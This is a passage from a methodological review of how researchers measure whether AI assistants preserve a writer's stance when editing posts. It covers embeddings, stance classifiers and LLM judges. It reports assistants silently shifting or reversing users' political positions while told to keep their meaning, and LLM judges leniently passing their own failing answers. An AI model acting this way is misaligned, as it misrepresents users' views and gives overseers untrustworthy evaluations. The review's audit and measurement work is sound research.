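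Flipping a verdict changes the similarity less in a long text, because the verdict makes up less of it. Suppose the minimum-wage sentence at (4, 1) is followed by nine background sentences at (4, 0), and the text's embedding is their average, (4, 0.1). Flipping the verdict moves the embedding to (4, −0.1), and the similarity is 0.999, compared with 0.88 for the sentence alone. Real models don't simply average sentences, but the same dilution is likely. Many models also ignore text beyond a maximum length, so a verdict at the end of a long essay may not affect the embedding.

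The link between similarity and opinion also varies by topic. In the tests by Blair and colleagues, Sentence-T5-XL predicted people's reactions correctly 81% of the time in one survey about abortion, but only 55.5% in a discussion of Canadian electoral reform. One possible reason is that the two sides of the abortion debate have more distinctive vocabularies.

Similarity scores are easier to interpret alongside the scores of reference texts. *The Sound of Absence* (2026), which studies models that match text with audio, rescales similarity so that an unrelated text scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1. On this scale, negated descriptions scored 1.05 to 1.07 against the affirmative versions, so they were slightly closer to the opposite statement than to a paraphrase. An audit of edits can do the same by scoring human copyedits and deliberately reversed texts as controls for each model, topic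 and length range. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, no cutoff will separate faithful edits from edits that reverse the stance.

### What direction can add

Subtracting the original text's embedding from the edited text's gives a vector that, unlike cosine similarity, shows the direction in which the edit moved the text. In the two-coordinate example, the vector for the edit that reverses the stance is (0, −2), so only the stance coordinate changes.

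Some evidence suggests that real embeddings contain usable directions of this kind. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model that matches text with images, and subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62, so "not" moved different concepts in a fairly consistent direction, even though ordinary similarity matching failed to use it.

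Blair and colleagues found something similar for opinions. Without changing Sentence-T5-XL, they used people's votes on each topic to learn which combinations of its embedding coordinates predicted agreement, then discarded the rest. On the difficult test, accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. In the example about religion and politics, the reversed comment's similarity fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and the faithful paraphrase's rose from 0.82 to 0.99. The method needed about 50 labeled comparisons per topic to outperform their general retrained model.

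Researchers could build a simple stance direction from mirrored pairs. They would subtract the embedding of each opposing text from that of its supporting partner, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. If u is this direction, then

signed shift = u · (edited embedding − original embedding)

A positive number means the edit moved the text toward support. The method amounts to a basic stance classifier, so it needs the same validation. If the supporting texts are also more polite, u will partly measure politeness. Scoring edits that change only tone or formality would expose this error.

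Two-dimensional plots, like those in which Abdulhai and colleagues showed AI edits moving essays mostly the same way, don't reliably separate changes in stance from changes in style. A plot has to compress hundreds of coordinates into two. One common method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the texts vary most, and these may reflect length, formality or vocabulary. Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting generally made the complexity of people's writing more uniform, and a shared change in style like this could move essays the same way on a plot without any change of opinion. Checking whether essays for and against a policy move in parallel wouldn't help, because both a change in formality and a pull toward one side could produce that pattern. Researchers would need to measure movement along a direction that has been tested as a measure of stance, or have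 people read the essays.

### Finding edits that need a closer look

Embedding similarity is still useful for finding edits that depart greatly from the original, such as when an assistant answers a post instead of editing it, drops half of an essay or adds several paragraphs on another subject. Such edits change the topic or much of the content, and embeddings are most sensitive to those changes. Because the model needs to process each version only once, researchers can screen every edit in a large audit.

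Embedding similarity can also help researchers decide which edits to check more carefully. They can rank edits against others with the same request, topic and approximate length, and send the lowest-scoring ones to a stronger instrument or a human reader. For long texts, they can match each original sentence to the most similar sentence in the edit. A sentence without a good match may be a concession or verdict that the assistant deleted. Researchers should also review a random sample of high-scoring edits, and any edit that adds or removes a word such as "not", because an edit that reverses the stance but leaves the rest of the text intact will usually score high.

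## Scoring both versions with a stance classifier

A stance classifier scores the original and the edit separately, so researchers can measure whether the edit shifted the writer's position, and in which direction. Entailment checks and embedding similarity compare the two texts directly.

Researchers first state the target as a claim, such as "the minimum wage should rise", and use the same claim for both versions. The classifier then scores the original and the edit separately, and the signed shift is the difference between the two scores.

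Many classifiers have only two labels, for and against, so they must label a neutral edit, such as (d) in the minimum-wage example, as one or the other.

### How classifiers learn to label stance

Much of the work on classifying stance goes back to a 2016 competition. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first on detecting stance in tweets. The organizers searched Twitter for hashtags that suggested support for a target, opposition to it, or neither. They kept tweets that ended with one of these hashtags, then deleted the hashtag so that classifiers couldn't rely on it. At least eight people labeled each remaining tweet.

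Mohammad and colleagues report in their companion paper that the organizers used only tweets on which at least 60% of the annotators agreed, and set aside the other 28%. Accuracy on this collection therefore reflects how well a classifier handles tweets whose stance most people could recognize. An assistant's hedged or balanced rewrite may be harder to classify.

Nineteen teams trained classifiers on 2,914 tweets about five targets and tested them on 1,249 later ones. The best team's average F-score for "favor" and "against" was 67.8 out of 100. A simple classifier built by the organizers scored 69.0. It recorded which words, short phrases and letter sequences appeared in a tweet, and learned from the labeled examples how strongly each one indicated a stance.

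Giving every tweet its target's most common label, without using the text, scored 65.2. Most tweets about Hillary Clinton opposed her, for example, so the target alone was a strong clue to the stance. The organizers' classifier had a clearer advantage over this baseline when they scored each target separately and averaged the results (58.0 against 40.1). An audit of edits needs this kind of per-target check because the target is the same in both versions, so a classifier can detect drift only from the text.

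Newer classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model or embedding model, so they need fewer labeled examples. They still learn what counts as support from those examples.

### Why confidence is not intensity

Most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1. Like an entailment probability, this number measures confidence in a label, not strength of opinion. The SemEval annotators judged whether they could infer a tweet's stance, not how strong it was, so a classifier trained on their labels estimates how likely a text is to be labeled "for". A forceful statement and a mild one could both score 0.98 if both are clearly in favor.

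The classifiers that Tsirtsis and colleagues built show how the number arises. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of all the texts labeled "in favor" and, separately, of all those labeled "against". A new text's score depends on how much closer it is to one average than to the other:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>for</sub> − s<sub>against</sub>) / τ</sup>)

Here s<sub>for</sub> and s<sub>against</sub> are the text's cosine similarities to the two averages, and τ, the temperature, controls how quickly the score approaches 0 or 1. The measured shift for the same pair of texts therefore depends on τ. If an edit widens the gap between the similarities from 0.02 to 0.04, the score rises from 0.73 to 0.88 with τ = 0.02, a shift of 0.15. With τ = 0.01, it rises from 0.88 to 0.98, a shift of 0.10.

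The researchers chose the temperature at which the score best predicted the labels of 20 texts on each side. This makes the score a better estimate of probability, but the labels don't record how strongly each text takes its side. Because the temperature differs by topic, a shift of 0.10 on feminism may not represent the same change in stance as a shift of 0.10 on gun control.

A rise in score can be ambiguous. In one of their examples, a Twitter user wrote that wanting to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist, and the post scored 0.70 for support of feminism. A Llama model's version began "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and scored 0.97. The edit may have strengthened the opinion, or it may have replaced irony with a plain statement that is easier to classify. Only readers can determine how much of the rise comes from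 a stronger opinion.

Calibrating the scores against graded human ratings would take four steps:

1. Select originals and edits on each topic from across the range of scores.
2. Ask readers to rate how strongly each text supports or opposes the target, without telling them which texts are edits.
3. Fit a curve that converts scores to average ratings, separately for originals and edits.
4. If the two curves match, report shifts in rating points instead of raw scores.

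If the curves differ, the same score corresponds to different strengths of opinion in human texts and AI rewrites, so part of the raw shift is an artifact. A flat stretch in a curve marks a range where the classifier can't distinguish mild from strong opinions. Researchers can instead train a model on graded ratings from the start, such as the ratings students gave their own debate posts.

### P3SUM: steering and scoring with the same classifier

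*P3SUM* (2023) was an early attempt to measure stance preservation with a classifier, and it also used the classifier to improve preservation. Liu, Feng and colleagues first found that summaries from six existing systems had a different political label (left, center or right) from their articles more than half the time.

They then built a system that starts from random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, the classifier labels the current draft, and the system adjusts the draft toward the article's label. The final summary's label matched the article's in 54.4% of cases on POLITICS, a collection of political news, and 55.3% on CNN/DM, about the same as on XSUM. Without the classifier's guidance, the POLITICS figure fell to 33.7%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

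Because the same classifier guided the summaries and scored them, the system could have raised its score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. To partly address this, human evaluators checked summaries of 150 POLITICS articles, 50 from each political category. They judged that 59.1% of the summaries preserved the article's stance, compared with 54.4% according to the classifier. Liu, Feng and colleagues took the similar averages as evidence that automatic scoring was sound.

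This supports the overall rate, but two measures can have similar averages and still differ on which summaries changed. The evaluators also judged only the new system's summaries, so the check doesn't confirm that the system beat its competitors. They found only 49.3% of those summaries factually faithful, so preserving the stance did not ensure accuracy.

### The audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues

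The largest study to apply stance classifiers to AI edits is by Tsirtsis and colleagues. It first appeared in May 2026 and now covers 13 topics and nine models, drawn from OpenAI and the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The models improved tweets from the SemEval collection and wrote posts from single-sentence arguments in UKP, a collection of labeled sentences from the web.

Every model received a system prompt with instructions to "make posts clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning" and to write two or three sentences. Many originals are only one sentence long, so the length requirement encouraged models to add material.

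The researchers scored each text with five classifiers of the kind described above, each built on a different embedding model. They averaged the five scores, giving more weight to those from classifiers that were more accurate on the 20 texts per side. The combined classifier correctly classified 86.6% of the tweets and 90.1% of the UKP sentences, excluding texts that annotators had labeled as neither for nor against.

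To estimate the average signed shift, they fitted a mixed-effects model for each combination of topic and editing model:

shift = average + effect of original side + adjustment for the text + adjustment for the request wording + remaining error

The adjustments account for similarity among edits of the same text and among edits made with the same wording. The researchers fitted the model with Bayesian statistics and called an average shift significant if its 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, excluded zero.

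When gemma-3-12b-it improved tweets, the average stance shifted significantly on all six topics, toward support on every topic except atheism. Qwen3-8B showed a significant shift only on feminism, and it was moderate. These averages don't show flips, which the next table reports for two of the nine models. "For → against" is the share of edits of supporting texts that the classifiers labeled as opposing.

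| Topic | Classifier accuracy | gemma-3-12b-it: for → against | gemma-3-12b-it: against → for | gpt-5.6-luna: for → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving tweets** | | | | | |
| Abortion | 87.6% | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 92.0% | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Atheism | 85.7% | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 85.0% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
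| Feminism | 81.6% | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 89.8% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| **Turning arguments into posts** | | | | | |
| Abortion | 83.8% | 2.2% | 43.5% | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| Cloning | 93.4% | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Death penalty | 93.0% | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Gun control | 82.6% | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalization | 92.8% | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
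| Minimum wage | 90.4% | 1.8% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 92.5% | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| School uniforms | 93.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

The newer gpt-5.6-luna flipped far fewer opposing tweets than gemma-3-12b-it did, but on feminism it still mostly flipped posts against it. All nine models did the same, with measured flips in 17.0–60.8% of edits to posts against feminism and 0.3–4.0% of edits to posts for it. On the death penalty, all nine flipped posts supporting it much more often than posts opposing it.

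The researchers also asked the models to write statements about each topic and scored those with the same classifiers. Models that expressed more support tended to shift edits further toward support, but the correlation was moderate. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to shift posts toward opposition. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

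The same study also audited X's "Explain this post" feature, which produces explanations instead of edits. The audit covered 1,170 single-sentence claims that Grok made about 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Many claims were neutral, which the study's stance classifiers couldn't handle, so the researchers used a language model, gpt-5.4, instead. Grok supported pro-life posts more than pro-choice posts by 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38). The difference was no longer significant without the guideline that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary".

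### Are the measured shifts real?

Some of the published stance flips are obvious to any reader. In one tweet, the writer asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3-32B changed this to a question about whether readers were "ready to embrace the power of experience", and the classifier's score for support of Clinton rose from 0.04 to 0.99. Another tweet mocked alarm about summer ice melting and ended with #climatechangehoax, but Ministral's version presented the alarm as sincere and added #ClimateAction.

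Other flips depend on the classifiers having no neutral label. A tweet saying that Jesus "wasn't real" became a post that called his impact undeniable "whether you believe in his divinity or not". The score for atheism fell from 0.76 to 0.11, so the edit counted as a flip, though a reader might well say it had only dropped the writer's position rather than reversed it. The examples confirm that models sometimes reverse a writer's stance, but the flip rates depend on how often the classifiers judge edits correctly.

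Using only posts that the classifiers had labeled correctly could produce false flips, because a classifier may label an original correctly by luck and then mislabel the edit. For the 268 tweets supporting feminism and the 511 opposing it, the published accuracy and F-score imply that the classifiers mislabeled about 24% and 15%, respectively. If errors on originals and edits were independent, an assistant that preserved every stance would appear to flip those same percentages of posts. In that case, classifier error alone could explain the 18.8% flip rate for gpt-5.6-luna.

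But the models flipped at most 4.0% of the posts for feminism, far below 24%. When a post is easy to classify, its edit evidently tends to be too. Random error therefore can't explain the pattern on feminism. An error in one direction still could, if AI-polished prose makes the classifiers lean toward "in favor".

The main analysis leaves out flips. For example, an edit of a post against feminism that scores 0.40 counts as a flip if it raises the score by more than 0.10. Leaving out flips removes the largest shifts toward support among opponents, so the main averages probably understate the measured shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the analysis with flips included and reached the same conclusions, so the exclusion did not create the slant. But the repeat analysis used the same classifiers, so it can't show whether the flips are genuine.

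The reported accuracy is partly in-sample because the researchers measured it on texts they had also used to build the classifiers. Each text was included in its own side's average, which brought that average slightly closer to the text. The accuracy figures also include the 20 texts per side that the researchers used to set the temperature and weights.

The size of this advantage depends on how many texts the average contains. Suppose a post has an average similarity of 0.60 to the other posts on its side. Including the post itself raises the average to 0.601 if there are 511 posts, but to 0.615 if there are 26. The second increase is three-quarters of the 0.02 gap in the temperature example.

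Twenty-six tweets oppose the climate change target, which states that climate change is a real concern. The published accuracy and F-score imply that the classifiers labeled all 26 correctly but mislabeled 29 of the 335 supporting tweets. Always answering "for" would have been right 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than the classifiers (92.0%). The 56.7% flip rate on this topic comes only from edits of those 26 tweets, so it is much less certain than it looks in the table.

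In-sample scoring can also distort the shifts. The original post helped define its side's average, but the edit did not. Even a perfectly faithful rewrite would therefore tend to score as slightly less committed to its side. Researchers can correct this easily by removing the original from the average before scoring either version:

average without post i = (n × average − embedding of post i) / (n − 1)

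where n is the number of posts in the average.

The best evidence that this problem is usually small is the researchers' cross-dataset test on abortion, the only topic in both collections. Classifiers trained on UKP sentences correctly classified 84.4% of the tweets, compared with 87.6% for classifiers trained on tweets. On the UKP sentences, classifiers trained on tweets scored 83.2%, compared with 83.8% for those trained on UKP sentences. Familiar texts and a familiar format together added at most about three percentage points. The test doesn't cover topics with few examples, such as climate change, and both collections contain only human writing.

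The study does not report how accurate its classifiers are on AI edits labeled by people, although every shift it measures depends on them working equally well on human and AI text. That assumption calls for caution because *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* found that ordinary polishing of scientific claims can change a verification model's estimate of the probability that the evidence supports them.

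As a check that uses AI rewrites, the researchers told gemma-3-12b-it that it held political views, in seven versions from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and repeated the editing. The measured shifts changed as expected, moving toward Clinton and away from Trump as the instructions became more liberal. On abortion, a conservative instruction weakened and even reversed the shift toward support.

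This is good evidence that the scores respond to real political differences between edits, but it doesn't show that a score shift of zero means no change in stance. A classifier that scored all polished prose as 0.05 more supportive would pass this check just as easily. Comparing two assistants, or two sets of instructions, is therefore safer than interpreting a single assistant's average shift.

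The evidence makes a real slant on feminism very likely, because the imbalance is large, it appears in all nine models, and readers can see the reversals for themselves. The exact percentages are much less certain. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving human participants because the classifiers may be inaccurate. The most useful next step would be for people to label a random sample of the edits from each side, including edits the classifiers did not count as flips.

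### Shortcuts that can imitate a change of stance

A stance classifier learns whatever cues separate supporting from opposing examples in its training data. If an edit adds or removes one of those cues, the score can change even if the opinion doesn't. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a method that searches for rewrites that keep a post's meaning but change a stance classifier's label.

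Researchers have used hashtags in place of human stance labels because hashtags are easy to search for. In *NLDS-UCSC at SemEval-2016 Task 6*, Misra, Ecker and colleagues (2017) collected extra training tweets with hashtags that they expected to indicate a stance on their own. Their system scored 59.4 in the competition, while guessing each target's most common label scored 65.2. The organizers had warned that people often use a seemingly favorable hashtag in a tweet that opposes the target.

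The organizers deleted the hashtags they had searched for but left others in the tweets. One tweet praised a fellow user and added #AbortionIsMurder. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote it as a tribute to a strong woman with the hashtag #ProChoice, and the result scored 0.94 for support of abortion. Readers would notice that hashtag too, so it should affect the classifiers' scores. Scoring both versions again without hashtags would show whether the stance of the remaining text also changed.

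A tweet can reveal a stance toward one politician by praising another. "Benghazi must be answered for #Jeb16" doesn't mention Clinton, but annotators could infer opposition to her. Mohammad and colleagues found that their classifier scored 75.0 when a tweet's opinion was about the target itself and 43.0 when it was about something else. If an assistant replaces "Jeb" with "a better candidate", it may remove the classifier's main clue even though the writer still opposes Clinton. A classifier that associates a name with one side may also miss an edit that turns praise for that person into criticism.

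Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone could identify stance. They took human sentiment labels and converted them to stances using the best mapping for each target. This method scored 57.2, compared with 69.0 for their text classifier.

Stance classifiers rely on sentiment. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) added and removed emotional words in test examples and found that adding negative words to supporting texts was particularly likely to mislead two models. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found false associations between sentiment and stance in LLMs as well.

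This matters for the tweet results because editing can change sentiment. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words in the self-driving car essays. Writers' own revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%, while LLM edits changed them much more and tended to put arguments in more positive terms. If a classifier treats positive language as support, such edits would appear to favor almost every target.

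Atheism, the exception in the results for gemma-3-12b-it, also fits this explanation. It was the only SemEval target for which most tweets used positive language, and most of those tweets opposed atheism. A classifier could have learned from cheerful religious posts that positive language about this topic signals opposition. It would then score the same cheerful editing as a shift toward feminism and away from atheism.

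Sentiment probably isn't the whole explanation, though. If it were, we would expect more flips toward Trump than away from him, but gemma-3-12b-it flipped about 8% in each direction. Not all models make arguments sound more positive, either. In *CLEAR* (2025), a Llama 3.1 model rewrote arguments to improve them, and 335 of the rewrites became clearly less positive while 211 became clearly more positive.

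An experiment could show how much of the shift comes from tone. Human editors would make opposing posts more cheerful and courteous without weakening the opposition, and readers would confirm that the stance had not changed. Any average rise in the classifiers' scores would then be an artifact of tone, and researchers could compare it with the shift they had measured for the AI's edits.

A stance classifier can sometimes do well by relying on the target or on single words, with little use of the rest of the text. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) reports a test in which assigning every text the most common stance for its target reached 67%, about the same as a BERT model that used both the text and the target. The paper also gives examples in which BERT may have relied on words such as "ridiculous". In an audit, such shortcuts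 can hide drift, because a classifier that labels nearly everything about a target as opposed will assign the same label to an original and to an edit that reverses its stance.

Researchers can expose both kinds of error by deliberately altering texts. They can change the hashtag, name or emotional tone while keeping the stance, then reverse the stance while keeping those features. A usable classifier's score should barely change in the first case and change sharply in the second.

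### New topics

A stance classifier trained on last year's topics may not work on the news topics people ask assistants to edit posts about this year. *Stance Detection on Social Media* explains that researchers have usually trained a separate classifier for each target. Sentiment analysis can use one general model because words such as "awful" are negative almost everywhere, whereas "wall" or "choice" suggests a stance only on particular topics. Even with labeled tweets for all five SemEval targets, one classifier trained on all of them scored 62.1, while separate classifiers scored 69.0.

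Results were much worse when classifiers had no labeled tweets for the target. The SemEval organizers asked teams to classify 707 tweets about Trump without any training labels for him, and the best team scored 56.3. *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016) reports that a word-based classifier trained on the other five targets scored 28.4 on the Trump tweets, slightly below the 29.7 from always guessing "against".

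Later models can handle new targets better. Zero-shot models take the target as an input and need no labeled examples of it, and *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) credits them with making stance detection practical for many more topics. But *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey, found that even advanced methods sometimes fail on completely new targets, such as new political candidates.

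Tsirtsis and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it doesn't retrain the embedding model. For a new topic, researchers only need enough labeled texts to calculate an average for each side, plus others to set the temperature and check the accuracy. Those texts should come from several kinds of supporters and opponents. If every example against a new tax comes from business owners, the classifier may learn to recognize business owners, and an edit that removes "as a shop owner" could look like a change of opinion.

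## Asking a language model to judge the edit

Researchers can ask an LLM judge about a new target without collecting labeled examples, and can let it answer "neutral". They can also ask about changes that stance classifiers don't report, such as a deleted concession. But the judge's answers can depend on how researchers word the question, which text comes first, and what they tell the judge about who wrote each text.

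### How accurate current judges are

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several LLMs on labeling texts as for, against or neutral toward a target. GPT-5.6 matched the human label on 78.5% of 3,006 English examples and 74.7% of 2,584 Chinese conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 matched it on 74.8% and 72.5%, respectively. Both models labeled many texts per request with extended reasoning turned off, so they might do better under other conditions.

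Most of the errors involved the neutral label. On the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 made about 655 errors but confused support with opposition in only 35 of them. A reported flip between support and opposition is therefore probably more trustworthy than a reported move to or from neutral. Still, those 35 errors are 1.4% of the texts, which is close to the assistant's own flip rate if it flips only 1% or 2% of posts, so it is worth having people check the flips that a judge reports.

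GPT-5.6 was less accurate on claims than on short noun phrases, with F-scores, averaged over the three labels, of 70.7 and 78.0. Audits mostly use claims, such as "the minimum wage should rise". Accuracy can also vary between targets in one collection. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), GPT-5.2's agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.66 for stance toward India and 0.78 toward Pakistan.

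LLM judges have more trouble with strength of opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), people rated on a seven-point scale how far 100 model-written responses leaned left or right. Their average ratings correlated at 0.63 with the average scores of three LLM judges. This correlation is high enough to show a general trend, but too low to measure a small shift in one post.

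The model's accuracy may also differ between originals and edits. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared LLM judgments with human judgments on 20 datasets and found less agreement on machine-written text than on human-written text. Those models are now old, and the two kinds of text came from different tasks. But if the same gap occurred in an audit, it could be mistaken for a change in stance.

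### Labeling each version or comparing the two

In separate labeling, researchers give the judge one version at a time, as they would a stance classifier, without indicating whether it is the original or the edit. They can then enter the two labels in a transition matrix.

When a judge labels the original and edited texts separately, an error in either label can look like drift. At GPT-5.6's 78.5% accuracy, independent errors would make the labels differ for about 36% of texts whose stance had not changed, though a judge will often make the same mistake on both versions, which would lower this figure. Separate labels can also miss small changes in stance, because both versions may fall in the same category.

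In a side-by-side comparison, the judge is given both versions and reports what changed. This makes a deleted "probably" much easier to find. But asking what changed may lead the judge to report a change where there is none, and the order of the texts can affect its answer. It therefore makes sense to calculate drift rates from labels given to each text separately, and to use side-by-side comparison to find lost details.

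A rubric for the minimum-wage example could use these questions:

| Property | What the judge sees | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One version | Does the writer express a position on whether the minimum wage should rise? | Yes; no |
| Polarity | One version | If so, what is the position? | For; against; neutral |
| Intensity | One version | If the writer takes a side, how strongly? | Tentatively; firmly; insistently |
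| Certainty | One version | How sure does the writer sound that a raise would cost jobs? | Doesn't say; possible; probable; certain |
| Reservations | Both versions | Which concessions, conditions or doubts appear in only one version? | A quotation from that version; none |

The intensity answers need examples. "On balance I would raise the minimum wage" could illustrate "tentatively", "We should raise the minimum wage" could illustrate "firmly", and "We must raise the minimum wage now" could illustrate "insistently". Requiring an exact quotation for each reservation lets a program check that the words appear in one version and not the other.

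The original sentence about the minimum wage should get the answers "yes", "for", "firmly" and "probable". The new punctuation in edit (a) doesn't change them. Edit (b) changes "probable" to "certain", and edit (c) removes the reservation about jobs. Edit (d) makes the sentence neutral, and edit (e) changes "for" to "against". A single question such as "Did the edit preserve the stance?" would get the same "no" for (d) and (e), and could easily get a "yes" for (b).

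The safest approach is to put each question in a separate request. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges' scores depended on the order of the criteria in a prompt and on the order in which the possible scores were listed. Researchers can reduce the second effect by rotating the list of scores.

### The writer's position, not the judge's

Each question in the rubric is about the writer's position, not whether the judge agrees with the text. Studies of "LLM stance" often measure that agreement instead.

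In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked language models how much they agreed with policy statements, using a prompt that began "You are a voter being asked for opinions." They negated the statements or changed their grammar, then checked whether each model's answers changed as they should. Among statements on which the model took a clear side both times, the share of inconsistent answers reached 27.0% for the least consistent combination of model and rewrite. They then copied internal activations from the run on the original statement into the run on the rewritten one and found that the middle-to-late layers carried much of the shift.

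These results concern the model's own agreement, because it didn't have to identify a writer's position. They are a reason to test judges on negated sentences, but they don't show how often a judge would misread one.

### What can influence a judge

Most research on how the order of texts affects a model's judgment concerns judgments of quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of summaries. The order affected the model's choice in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

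Suppose a judge is asked which version supports a policy more strongly. If it favors the second text and the edit always comes second, the assistant will appear to strengthen support even if it changes nothing. Researchers can ask again with the texts swapped and treat contradictory judgments as no difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used this rule to compare the quality of answers.

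Labels that identify the author can also affect a model's judgment. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models judged literary texts and chose the AI-written ones 25.8 percentage points more often when labels falsely credited a person. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The sets averaged about 4.9 when labeled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labeled "another language model", regardless of who had selected them.

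Labeling the author had a much smaller effect in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models rated their agreement with statements. Telling the models that a person or an LLM had written a statement changed the ratings by less than one percentage point. Labels may therefore matter more when models judge quality than when they judge content. Asking whether an edit is "faithful" could lead a model to judge quality, so neutral names such as "Text 1" and "Text 2" are safer.

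A judge may recognize polished AI prose, so giving the versions neutral names doesn't fully hide which one is the edit. To measure how much the labels "original" and "edited" affect the judge's answers, researchers can apply them correctly in one set of requests, swap them in another, and compare the answers.

Judges may also be too lenient toward their own work. Pombal and colleagues tested this with requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. In a coding test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The bias was worse in side-by-side comparisons than when judges scored answers separately. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias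 but didn't remove it.

The evidence on whether models favor their own writing is mixed. When story ideas were shown without labels, Chae and colleagues found no overall preference among models for their own ideas, after accounting for the quality of the ideas, the strictness of the judges and two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But their method deliberately removed each model's writing style, which edited text keeps. A judge could also be lenient without favoritism if it makes the same mistakes as the assistant. A model that takes a sarcastic tweet literally might turn it into sincere praise, then judge the edit faithful for the same reason. Using judges from a different model family than the assistant reduces both risks.

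Political names can also influence judges. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), adding a far-right party's name to immigration statements made LLMs 17.2 percentage points more likely to label them negative. An edit that only deletes a party's name could therefore appear to change the stance.

Small changes to the instructions can change a model's labels. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label tweets about abortion. Human labelers had marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposing it. One model's estimate of that share was 43.9% with a plain instruction, 37.1% with added language about safety and fairness, and 53.9% when the model could reason first. All three models used the "none" label too often. A judge with this tendency would probably miss some flips, because it would label one of the two versions as having no stance.

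Larger models may be less sensitive to prompt wording, but researchers shouldn't assume so. In an annotation test from *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) argues for treating a prompt as a measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. For an audit, this means writing several versions of each question in advance and reporting how much the results vary across them.

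### Stance Drift: writing an argument and reading it back

*Stance Drift* (Liu et al., October 2026) measures how well a stance survives when one LLM call writes an argument and another reads it. The study covers 112 debate propositions and nine models. In each trial, a model received a proposition and one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. A second call to the same model, with no record of the first, read the argument and chose one of the five stances. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of proposition and assigned stance.

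This tests writing and reading together, not editing. An editing assistant starts with a person's own sentences, which give it far more information about the stance than a label does, so the preservation rates below aren't estimates of how often assistants preserve a draft's stance.

| Model | Overall | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
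| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.168 | 0.903 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.954 | 0.505 | 0.851 | 0.161 | 0.942 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.857 | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.996 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 | 0.982 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.933 | 0.108 | 0.717 | 0.310 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.939 | 0.268 | 0.402 | 0.441 | 0.677 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.114 | 0.617 |
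| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.368 | 0.768 | 0.442 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.621 | 0.484 | 0.313 | 0.244 | 0.527 |
| GPT-5.4 with reflection and reasoning | 0.775 | 0.961 | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.918 |

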